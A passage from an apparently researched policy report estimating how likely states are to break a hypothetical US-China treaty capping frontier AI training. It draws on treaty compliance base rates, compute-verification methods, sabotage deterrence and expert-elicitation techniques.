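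The data leave out alliances that deter every attack. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test of this kind, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO is missing because its members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of September 2001, and the dataset covers only wars between states. If aggressors target countries whose allies look unreliable, as some researchers argue, the counts make alliances in general look less reliable than they are.

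Alliances are useful evidence for forecasting an AI pact because a state can't hide a failure to join an ally's war. But a training cap would require a state to refrain from something it might be able to do unseen, rather than to do something expensive in public.

### What the treaty records contain

Arms control agreements are the right sort of promise to study, but the large datasets do not record whether states kept them. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates of signature and entry into force. Averell Schmidt's dataset covers 71,463 treaties and 276,821 ratifications, withdrawals and other legal acts from 1873 to 2020. It would help an analyst estimate how often states leave treaties, but not how often they cheat, because governments do not give notice when they break a treaty in secret.

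*Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identifies more than 4,800 lawful treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. The states most prone to leaving include Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, even relative to the number of treaties they join, so frequent withdrawal is poor evidence of bad faith. Withdrawals also cluster in periods such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, so an average over the whole century would understate the risk in a turbulent decade.

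Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Governments that leave international organisations often come back, according to United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). An analyst who counts withdrawal as the end of a pact should therefore allow for some chance of return, though a few years' absence could be enough to ruin a pact meant to stop a race.

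Case studies examine cheating in more detail, but most of them start from a known violation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) covers Germany after Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. These cases can teach a good deal about how other governments respond to a breach, but they cannot yield a base rate because they were chosen for the violations. The institute, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, has since claimed that authoritarian states hostile to the West "typically violate" restrictions that become inconvenient (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Testing that claim requires a base rate, so someone would also have to count the inconvenient restrictions that such states kept.

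The US government publishes regular findings on other countries' compliance, and New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* follows those on Moscow from 1984 to 2020. These findings are one party's account of its rival. During Trump's first term, the Federation of American Scientists complained that his administration was using the compliance report to justify getting rid of treaties. The accusations may still be true, but a government that wants to leave a treaty has a reason to call a doubtful case a violation.

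### Does a good record mean that treaties work?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their treaties, as one should expect. A treaty needs each party's consent, so governments sign texts that suit them. Officials then save effort by following the rules instead of repeatedly reconsidering them, and many feel bound by a promise. The Chayeses accepted that some governments cheat deliberately, but they thought most breaches come from ambiguous wording, governments' lack of capacity to carry out their promises, and the time that compliance takes. They therefore preferred clearer rules, consultation and technical help over sanctions.

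A training cap would produce breaches of this kind. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and later uses another 6 × 10²³ to improve it. Whether the company has broken a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on how the pact defines a training run.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because governments promise what they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives its parties more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. If the United States and China capped training runs at ten times the size of anything either had planned, both would comply without changing their plans. That compliance would be no reason to expect them to keep a cap low enough to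 constrain them, such as 10²⁴ operations.

Researchers have difficulty separating a treaty's effect on its members from differences between the states that join and those that don't. Suppose 60 governments would follow a rule 95% of the time with or without a treaty, and 40 others would follow it half the time. If only the 60 sign, members will comply far more often than non-members even though the treaty has had no effect.

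The best-known test of whether agreements constrain states concerns monetary rather than security commitments. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an obligation, under Article VIII of its charter, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the commitment constrained them. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a statistical model of who signs to allow for unobserved differences between signatories and non-signatories, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and still found an effect. The exchange did not settle how much of the effect was real, because matching accounts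 only for differences that researchers have measured, while von Stein's approach depends on assumptions about those they haven't.

If a new pact demands about as much of its members as past treaties did, the old compliance rate is a fair starting point for forecasting how signatories will behave. This holds even if treaties change nobody's behaviour, because the signatories of past treaties also chose to join. But a halt to frontier AI would require governments to give up something they are now spending heavily to get, and a compliance rate drawn mostly from undemanding treaties would be far too optimistic about it.

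### Regimes with and without inspectors

One adjustment is for verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five arrangements covering technologies with both civilian and military uses, looking for lessons for AI. It found non-compliance, or at least obstruction, in all five.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Main problem described | How it became known |
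|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, and inspectors followed up |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, including short-notice challenge inspections | Syria's continued use of chemical weapons | International investigations |
| New START | Yes, between the two parties | Russia's refusal to resume inspections | Openly |
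| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet biological weapons programme | Defectors revealed it from 1989 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | No | Russia's blocking of updates to the control lists | Openly |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and their best evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran for about 16 years before the first defector described it. Iran's covert nuclear programme began in the late 1990s and came to light within a few years, but its first public exposure also came from opponents of the government. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the nuclear non-proliferation regime had a body that could inspect sites, find Iran in violation, and report it to the UN Security Council.

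The IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, cannot punish violators by force, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) draws a similar lesson from disputes under three US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties. Resolving them often depended more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether both parties still saw arms control as a way to protect themselves.

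Counts of known violators are a poor basis for comparing these regimes because they depend on how much cheating is detected. Suppose two treaties have 100 parties each. Under the first, five parties cheat and inspectors find four of them. The second has no inspectors, and 15 parties cheat but only three are discovered. The known violation rate is 4% for the first treaty and 3% for the second, so the second looks slightly better even though three times as many of its parties cheat.

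Every count of past violations has this bias, because undiscovered violators are counted as compliant. An analyst in 1988 who counted only proven violations would have listed the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, although its programme was by then 15 years old and among the largest ever built. Counts for recent years are especially unreliable, since some of the violations now under way will be discovered only later. If analysts knew what fraction of violations were discovered, they could divide the known rate by it to estimate the true rate, but they can't observe that fraction directly because they don't know how many violations remain hidden.

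### Three base rates for one training cap

Suppose the United States and China signed a ten-year pact capping training runs, and an analyst wanted to estimate the chance that at least one of them would break it before it expired.

An analyst might begin with the rates at which states have broken alliances. These rates apply to each time war tested an alliance, not to each year, so she has to assume how many comparable tests the pact would face. She might assume one, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a sudden advance in AI that makes compliance less attractive.

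Chiba, Johnson and Leeds put the share of commitments kept at two-thirds, which implies a 33% risk of defection. Leeds and colleagues put it at 74.5%, which implies a risk of about 26%. Storm lists 44 cases after 1945, 38 of them violations, which implies a risk of 86%.

Nuclear treaties between rivals look like a closer match. Between 1972 and 2011, Washington and Moscow brought into effect six treaties limiting their nuclear forces: the SALT I interim agreement, the ABM Treaty on missile defences, the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START I, SORT and New START. The United States accused Moscow of a major breach of three of them, the ABM Treaty from 1983, the INF Treaty in 2014 and New START in 2023. Counting each treaty until it ended or drew such an accusation gives about 77 treaty-years. Three breaches in 77 treaty-years is a rate of 3.9% a year per treaty, or 33% over ten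 years. Because three events are so few, a 90% confidence interval for the ten-year risk runs from about 10% to 63%, even if breaches occur at random at a constant rate.

Her third set is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban with inspectors and 193 members. Wasil and colleagues describe two members accused of using chemical weapons, Syria and, according to the United States, Russia. Members have accumulated roughly 5,000 years of membership since 1997, allowing for states that joined late. Counting both accused states as violators gives a risk of only 0.8% that either of two countries would violate the ban over ten years.

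Nearly all of those members had no chemical weapons to give up. Only eight declared stockpiles, including both of the accused states. Those eight account for about 185 member-years up to the present or the accusation, and the same calculation for them gives about 20%. This higher estimate illustrates, within a single treaty, the point Downs and his co-authors made about depth.

| Comparable cases | Known breaches | Implied ten-year risk for the hypothetical cap |
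|---|---|---|
| Alliances invoked by war, two centuries | About one-third | 33%, assuming one test |
| Alliances invoked by war, after 1945 | 38 of 44 | 86%, assuming one test |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties | 3 in 77 treaty-years | 33% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, all members | 2 in about 5,000 member-years | 0.8% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, declared possessors | 2 in about 185 member-years | 20% |

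The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. The figures in the first and fourth rows are easy to find in the literature or calculate from it, and an advocate could quote either as "the historical record".

The nuclear treaties and the chemical possessors seem the most relevant, because their members had to give up or limit weapons they already had. Their violation rates are roughly similar, at 33% and 20%, but Moscow committed all three nuclear breaches and one of the two chemical ones. Neither set includes a bilateral arms limit that China accepted, so an analyst who applies these rates to a US-China pact is assuming that Beijing or Washington would behave much as Moscow did.

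She still has to adjust her 33% estimate of the ten-year risk. If she thinks inspections under the AI pact would halve the odds of a breach, the risk falls from 33% (odds of one to two) to 20% (one to four). If she thinks Washington noticed only two-thirds of Moscow's major breaches, the count rises from 3 to 4.5 and the risk rises from 33% to about 45%. Both adjustments are guesses, and either could change whether a government should sign under the previous section's rules.

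The chemical calculation also treats the two parties' decisions as independent. Kaplow (2014) argues that when a state's willingness to comply depends on whether others comply, evidence of widespread cheating makes it more likely to cheat, while a long record of compliance makes it more likely to comply. Breaches should therefore cluster. A pact that has survived its first five years should have a lower estimated probability of defection than a new one, unless the rewards for cheating have grown.

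The alliance research gives little reason to lower the estimated probability of defection for democracies, though many people would expect them to keep their word more often. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found democracies less reliable at intervening on behalf of their allies. A later study, summarised for IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege rather than to domestic institutions. These findings concern promises to fight. A democracy may well find it harder than a dictatorship to hide an illegal data centre, but that argument about secrecy needs separate evidence.

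## How likely is a secret AI project to be found and stopped?

Every estimate of defection from a hypothetical AI pact includes an estimate, stated or not, of how well cheating would be detected. An analyst who starts from the record of past treaties and halves the odds of a breach because the new pact has inspectors is guessing how good the inspectors will be. An analyst who works from payoffs makes a similar guess, because a cheating state's chance of winning depends on how soon its rival finds out.

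People tend to confuse three probabilities: the chance that a state starts a secret project, the chance that the project stays hidden long enough, and the chance that a hidden project gets far enough to matter, say by producing a decisive military advantage. Leaders who expect discovery or failure have less reason to start, so the chance of an attempt depends on their beliefs about the other two. But a government may attempt something with a one-in-twenty chance of working if failure would do it little harm. Each probability needs its own evidence before anyone multiplies the three together.

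### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed numbers come from a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China deal. The forecasters estimate that, by the start of the deal, a Chinese effort could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate for the hidden stock, before they accounted for the chance of detection, was equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

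One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project that wins only if it stays undetected and progresses fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% "in this particular scenario" and concludes that the project would not be worth starting. The figure assumes that the project already exists, so it is not an estimate of whether China would try. Different combinations of the two chances could produce a figure in this range. A 30% chance of staying hidden, followed by a 30% chance of progressing fast enough, would give 9%, and better intelligence could lower that a lot. A 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of progressing fast enough would also give 9%, but the shortage of chips would then account for nearly all of the chance of failure.

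The range for hidden chips assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China makes a competent effort to hide chips, starting one year before the deal. A government that saw negotiations coming might start earlier, and an American administration might underfund its inspectors, which the planners assume won't happen. Either would make chips easier to hide. On the other hand, the standard is "unambiguous evidence", and Washington might have strong suspicions long before it had proof.

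In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the planners expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. That is just above the top of the supplement's range, so it is a pessimistic case rather than the central estimate. Alexander also writes as though 98.5% of *China's* chips would be audited, while the supplement counts shares of the *world's* computing power. If China owned 15% of the world's AI chips, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding about 9% of its own.

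The forecast of under 10% is for a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate for diversion. The planners assume that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. Out of the 200 million, the 80% interval for diversion runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75%. Allowing for detection would lower the median, which may explain why the scenario's project is smaller, but a project that did keep 1.5 million would presumably have better odds.

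The planners expect a secret project to progress slowly, mainly because the visible researchers would have about 200 times as much computing power. Alexander reports that even a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That depends on how fast algorithms improve. Plan A would make AI research public, so a hidden project could read it too. For that reason, the planners want visible progress to come mostly from adding chips rather than from better methods, which a hidden project could copy. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, 500,000 hidden chips could do after 4.8 years what the 100 million visible research chips could do when the deal began. If regulators halved the pace, it would take 9.6 years. These are estimates of when better methods would make up for the shortage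 of chips, not of when a hidden project would reach superintelligence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because officials would take months to agree on whether a new technique was dangerous while companies copied it. Another participant reported that one of the planners had conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since publishing everything might not discourage research enough.

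The planners themselves had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They would worry much more about a deal that began deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI was already speeding up its own development, than about one that began a year before AI could automate coding, as in the scenario. They also think the deal could easily fail for other reasons. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political transformation it needs.

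### What if the cheat only wants to slow its rival?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that signing Plan A and cheating would be a win for China even if its secret project failed, because American progress would still slow down. The reader concluded that the scenario was much more likely than 10%.

This treats the chance that a secret project would succeed as the chance that a state would attempt one. It also overlooks that China would slow the United States just as much by signing and complying. Slowing the United States is therefore a reason to sign, but whether it is also a reason to cheat depends on what China would lose if inspectors caught it and the United States went back to racing.

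Suppose an open race is worth 0 to a state, a kept pact is worth 1, and a successful secret project is worth 5. Discovery ends the pact and returns both sides to the race. If the project has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of being discovered, there is a 30% chance that neither happens and the state keeps the benefits of the pact. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.8. The state therefore does best by complying, which is worth 1, but would still prefer signing and cheating to staying out, which is worth 0.

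If the chance of discovery falls below 40%, cheating becomes the best choice, even though the chance of success is still only 10%. The AI Futures Project's conclusion that the project would not be worth starting therefore depends on failed projects being found reasonably often and on discovery harming the cheat, as well as on a low chance of success. The reader's objection is strongest against a pact under which a failed project would probably never be found.

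### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would have to check that known data centres were used only as their owners had declared, and look for computing power that nobody had declared.

One promising way to check known data centres is to record the data going in and out, repeat a few calculations chosen at random, and see whether the results match. Suppose inspectors can repeat one calculation in every thousand. A company that slips in 1,000 unauthorised calculations has a 37% chance of escaping notice, and the chance falls to 5% at 3,000. As long as the pact limits the size of each calculation, a large training run would need far more than 3,000. The method requires computers to give exactly the same answer each time, which they often don't at present, though the AI company Thinking Machines reports losing only about 5% in speed by making its results repeatable. Inspectors would also need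 a reliable way to tell from a program whether it is training a model or merely running one, and researchers are still working on that.

The monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. If it makes forbidden training on declared chips a thousand times slower, those chips help a cheat no more than a hidden stock 0.1% as large would. Tightening it further achieves little, because hidden chips are then the larger problem. Alexander estimates that the technology is one to two years from being ready. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

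Rodriguez and Cox also say that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. To find the rest, most proposals would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, partly because developers can increasingly split training across sites, so there may be no single giant building to find. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Its records, and those of designers such as Nvidia, would show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but they are less useful for chips that have since changed hands.

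The United States already has some experience trying to detect prohibited AI work. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes an official's claim that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of American export controls. The US government believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but wasn't sure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If the claim is true, intelligence agencies found the data centre even though export controls had failed to keep the chips out of it. That is encouraging for detection, but an agency that doesn't know how the chips arrived can't easily estimate how many others arrived the same way. DeepSeek was also a well-known company that released its models to the public, which a secret military project would not do.

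A July 2026 taxonomy of verification methods treats detection as feasible for facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though based on a single analysis. Whether that is good enough depends on the pact. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft agreement, if each ran at 40% of its theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

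| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes |

A facility with 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI cap in about three days, and one a tenth of that size could do it in a month. The draft would therefore require monitoring of any stock larger than 16 chips, and its inspectors would have to find sites far smaller than they can detect according to the taxonomy. Under Plan A, by contrast, 10,000 chips would be only one ten-thousandth of the visible research effort. Inspectors who could reliably find every site of that size would eliminate most of the danger. Plan A could withstand cheating that would ruin the MIRI draft, but MIRI's much lower cap would leave more time before a breach became dangerous.

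The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be found. If inspectors and spies have a 20% chance of finding it each year, independently of the years before, it has a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years and an 11% chance for ten. At 10% a year, the chances are 59% and 35%. Plan A's hidden project has poor odds partly because it needs so long. An unexpected improvement in algorithms would make it more likely to succeed and leave less time for it to be discovered.

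Historical cases don't settle the annual chance of detection. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for roughly 16 years. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and predicts that China would likewise find out about a secret American AI project. Neither case involved anything like chip accounting. A biological laboratory needs much less specialised equipment than an AI project with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the Soviet case probably understates the chance of detecting a large AI project, though perhaps not a small one.

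Governments could improve their chances of finding a secret project without waiting for a treaty. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that Washington build a data centre designed for verification, pay for research into verification methods, and use its intelligence agencies to monitor other countries' computing power. Intelligence monitoring needs nobody's permission and also helps governments judge whether to sign a pact.

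### When inspections threaten the state they reassure

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of what inspections reveal. A state will limit its weapons only if it can be sure that its rival is doing the same, so the rival has to let inspectors in. But inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a weapon is absent may also learn where other weapons are, how the defences work, and what an attacker should hit first, which would make the inspected state easier to attack. A pact is possible only if some level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other.

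Coe and Vaynman trace this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalries before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Iraq's government had to worry that anything inspectors learned about its leaders' security would help the United States remove them. On this account, a state that refuses inspections may still intend to comply, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than its rivals are likely to assume.

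The information used to verify an AI pact could also harm those who provide it, in at least two ways. A complete list of data centres would reassure a rival that none was missing, but the rival could also use it to choose targets. And inspectors who repeat a company's calculations may see its methods and its customers' data. Engineers can limit how fast data leaves the inspectors' computers, but this protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years, while copying out a page of text describing a new training method would take about 16 seconds.

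Inspectors could instead let the data centre's owner repeat the calculations on its own machines and show them only coded records of the results. This would keep the secrets safer, but the inspectors could no longer read the program to see what it was doing. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof might avoid this trade-off, because it can show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a tiny random sample of the calculations, but each proof would take even longer to produce for longer inputs.

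A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, argued that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Under Plan A, for example, publishing all AI research reduces the secrecy problem, because inspectors can't steal a method that is already public. But publication also gives that method to any hidden project, which then needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to find smaller sites. Keeping research secret would slow the hidden project but make the declared data centres harder to inspect.

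One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion proposed that Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories and keep the research secret from everyone else. Another replied that if one of those laboratories discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would have it, and each could run it without the other knowing. The pact would then survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to refuse to use it even when they thought the other might.

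Better inspection technology could make more kinds of access acceptable. The AI Futures Project hopes that lie detectors and methods of checking AI systems without exposing their secrets will make the parties very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. Neither has yet been shown to work well enough for that, and the pact would need them most in the years before they are ready.

### What happens after a project is found?

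A government that finds a secret project still has to stop it, or at least keep it from winning. It could impose sanctions, restart its own research, or attack. Plan A leaves much of this open. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the planners tells a critic that the proposal consists of research transparency and "MACD", and that nations would have to handle other problems case by case. MACD stands for mutually assured chip destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down.

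This threat works best against declared data centres, since both sides know where they are. It can deter an open breakout, in which a government seizes the monitored chips and trains whatever it likes. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for building up this "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed. But hidden chips would survive if the declared ones were destroyed, and the project that owned them might then have more computing power than anyone else.

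Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already exists without a pact. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think this would be relatively easy, so MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. If they are right, a state should be unlikely to try to break out even when it expects to build the technology successfully, because it would not expect to keep it.

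The most obvious difficulty is knowing when to act. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it can't show how capable the model inside is. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that American AI laboratories are badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. If so, Beijing may be able to see what the laboratories are doing and interfere, as MAIM requires. American companies would then weaken the deterrent by improving their security, which they have excellent reasons to do. The claim also doesn't establish that Washington can see into Chinese laboratories equally well.

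Poor observation can also produce false alarms. Another participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a secret project in an imagined world where the great powers had dismantled their chip industries. Suppose that, before any alarm, there is a 5% chance that China is running a secret project, and that American intelligence has a 70% chance of raising the alarm if it is and a 10% chance if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, 35 of the 50 real projects would set off an alarm, and so would 95 of the 950 cases with no project. Only 35 of the 130 alarms, or 27%, would be genuine.

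A president warned of a secret AI project would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of attacking. If a real project would do 10 units of harm, and a strike certain to destroy it would do 4 because China might retaliate, striking would make sense only if the project was more than 40% likely to be real. If the strike had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be 80%. A government that planned to cheat could make the same calculation and might conclude that its rival would hesitate even after a correct warning.

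China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, so a missile strike on a data centre in any of them could escalate and do enormous harm. A cyberattack is less provocative, but it may only delay the project, since copies of the models and research can survive elsewhere. Fear of sabotage may also lead states to protect and disperse their projects, which makes them harder to observe. If each side expects its rival's defences to improve until it can no longer strike, each has a reason to strike early on weak evidence.

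The participant who gave the 70% figure expected that a secret project would very probably be bombed once spies had found it, since governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would clearly be serious. He thought governments would foresee this and not try. Another participant disagreed, arguing that both countries would always gain power from an AI somewhat more capable than the pact allowed. Greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower cap, he argued, but they would be tempted to exceed that one too. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep commitments out of honour. None of them offered evidence about how real governments would choose. The 70% chance of discovery also assumes a world without a chip industry, so it can't simply be applied to one in which data centres are everywhere.

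A pact with inspections gives governments a way to check for false alarms, which a threat of sabotage alone does not. Suppose the United States can demand a visit to the suspected site after the first alarm, and that the visit is as reliable as the original intelligence, with independent errors. If the visit also points to a secret project, the chance that one exists rises from 27% to 72%. That is high enough to justify the strike that was certain to work, but still not the one with an even chance of working. If the visit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%, and a government that had been considering an attack can wait.

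## How do analysts put a probability on a state's defection?

A president who hears of a suspected secret AI project needs to know how likely such a project was before the alarm. The 5% in the example above was invented. The great powers have no binding limit on frontier AI, so there are no past violations to count in estimating a real figure.

American and Chinese researchers also struggle to estimate a related probability, the chance that military AI will set off a crisis. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson finds "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating it. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the same US-China dialogue, says the probability cannot be calculated because there is too little data on real failures. He adds that current ratings of such risks rely largely on experts' subjective judgement.

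Any estimate of defection from a hypothetical pact depends on judgement. Analysts have several procedures for making that judgement more careful. These procedures differ in who makes the judgement and in how much of the reasoning an outsider can check afterwards.

### Starting from past cases

A single analyst can adjust a base rate from past agreements, as in the training-cap example, and produce one probability and a list of reasons.

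Scott Alexander's two precedents on Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal, imply a base rate, though he doesn't calculate one. START I and New START were in force for a combined total of about 27 years before Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the Iran deal adds about two. START I ran its full term, but New START and the Iran deal collapsed, which makes two collapses in 29 years, or 6.9% a year. At that rate, a pact would have a 51% chance of collapsing within ten years and 97% within fifty. With only two collapses in the sample, the true rate could easily be half or double 6.9%.

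An analyst's first big judgement is which past cases to compare the pact with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would look more like American and Soviet coordination during the Second World War than a signed treaty. Officials would be in constant contact and would plan together without fully trusting each other. He points out that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project at the time. An analyst who accepted this comparison would have only one case and would have to decide whether the spying counted as defection.

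The second step is to adjust the starting odds. Suppose an analyst starts from odds of one to one and halves them three times, because the AI pact has inspectors, because its signatories are frightened, and because they would lose trade if they cheated. The odds fall to one to eight, so three adjustments that each look modest cut the estimated probability of defection from 50% to 11%. The adjustment for inspectors may also count their effect twice, since START I and New START had inspectors too and the starting odds may already reflect that.

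### Breaking defection into steps

Another analyst might divide a covert breakout into stages and estimate the probability of each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state under a ten-year cap on training has a 30% chance of starting a secret project. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the project stays hidden for as long as necessary. If the project stays hidden, there is a 15% chance that it gives the state a decisive advantage. The chance of a successful breakout is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.15, or 2.7%.

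The 30% chance that the state starts the project is made up of a 12% chance that it gets caught, a 15.3% chance that the project stays hidden but achieves nothing decisive, and a 2.7% chance that it stays hidden and is decisive. A newspaper could report either 30% or 2.7% as "the risk of defection". A lawyer would want the 30% figure, because the state breaks the pact as soon as it starts the project. A defence ministry preparing for a decisive surprise would want the 2.7% figure.

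Dividing 2.7% by 30% gives 9%, the chance that a project succeeds once the state has started it. The AI Futures Project's estimate of under 10% for its imagined Chinese project is also a probability of success once the project has started.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chance of an attempt | Chance of decisive success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% |
| Attempt: 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
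| Attempt: 60% | 60% | 5.4% |
| Stays hidden: 30% | 30% | 1.35% |
| Stays hidden: 90% | 30% | 4.05% |
| Gets far enough: 5% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Gets far enough: 45% | 30% | 8.1% |

Halving any input halves the chance of success, so the analyst should spend most of her time on the input whose uncertainty is largest relative to its size. Here that is the chance of getting far enough, whose highest value is nine times its lowest. If she only wants to know whether the state will break the pact, the last two inputs matter only as evidence of what its leaders expect.

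That exception is a problem because leaders are more likely to try when they expect to get away with it. Suppose inspections are equally likely to be weak or strong. The three inputs are 50%, 90% and 25% if inspections are weak, and 10%, 30% and 5% if they are strong. The averages are still 30%, 60% and 15%. But the chance of success is 11.25% with weak inspections and 0.15% with strong ones, which averages 5.7%. Multiplying the three averages gives 2.7%, less than half of that.

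The mistake is using the average chance of staying hidden instead of the chance given that the state has chosen to try. Most attempts happen when inspections are weak, so the correct second input is 80% and the third is about 24%. An analyst who asks a chip specialist for one input and a China specialist for another can easily make this mistake, because each specialist may be imagining a different pact.

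A decomposition also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. The 2.7% estimate covers a state that builds its own system in secret, but not one that steals a finished model or seizes its monitored data centres and trains openly. Each of those routes needs its own branch, and the chance of a breakout by any route is higher than the chance by one route alone.

### Asking a panel of experts

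No single analyst knows enough about chips, espionage and Chinese politics to estimate every input. In a structured expert elicitation, an organiser gives several specialists the same background material and a precisely worded question, then privately asks each for a probability and their reasons. Answering in private stops junior members from simply following the most senior one.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. The organiser circulates the experts' answers and reasons without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for several rounds. In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, from a Soviet planner's viewpoint, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from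 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest was only a little more than twice the lowest. Agreement alone can't show whether the experts learned from one another's reasons or some drifted towards the group.

Panels don't always converge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. They spent months on questions about catastrophic risks, first alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments. At the end, the AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. Although these figures concern extinction, they suggest that a panel on defection might also end with two groups that disagree, and that its organiser would have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

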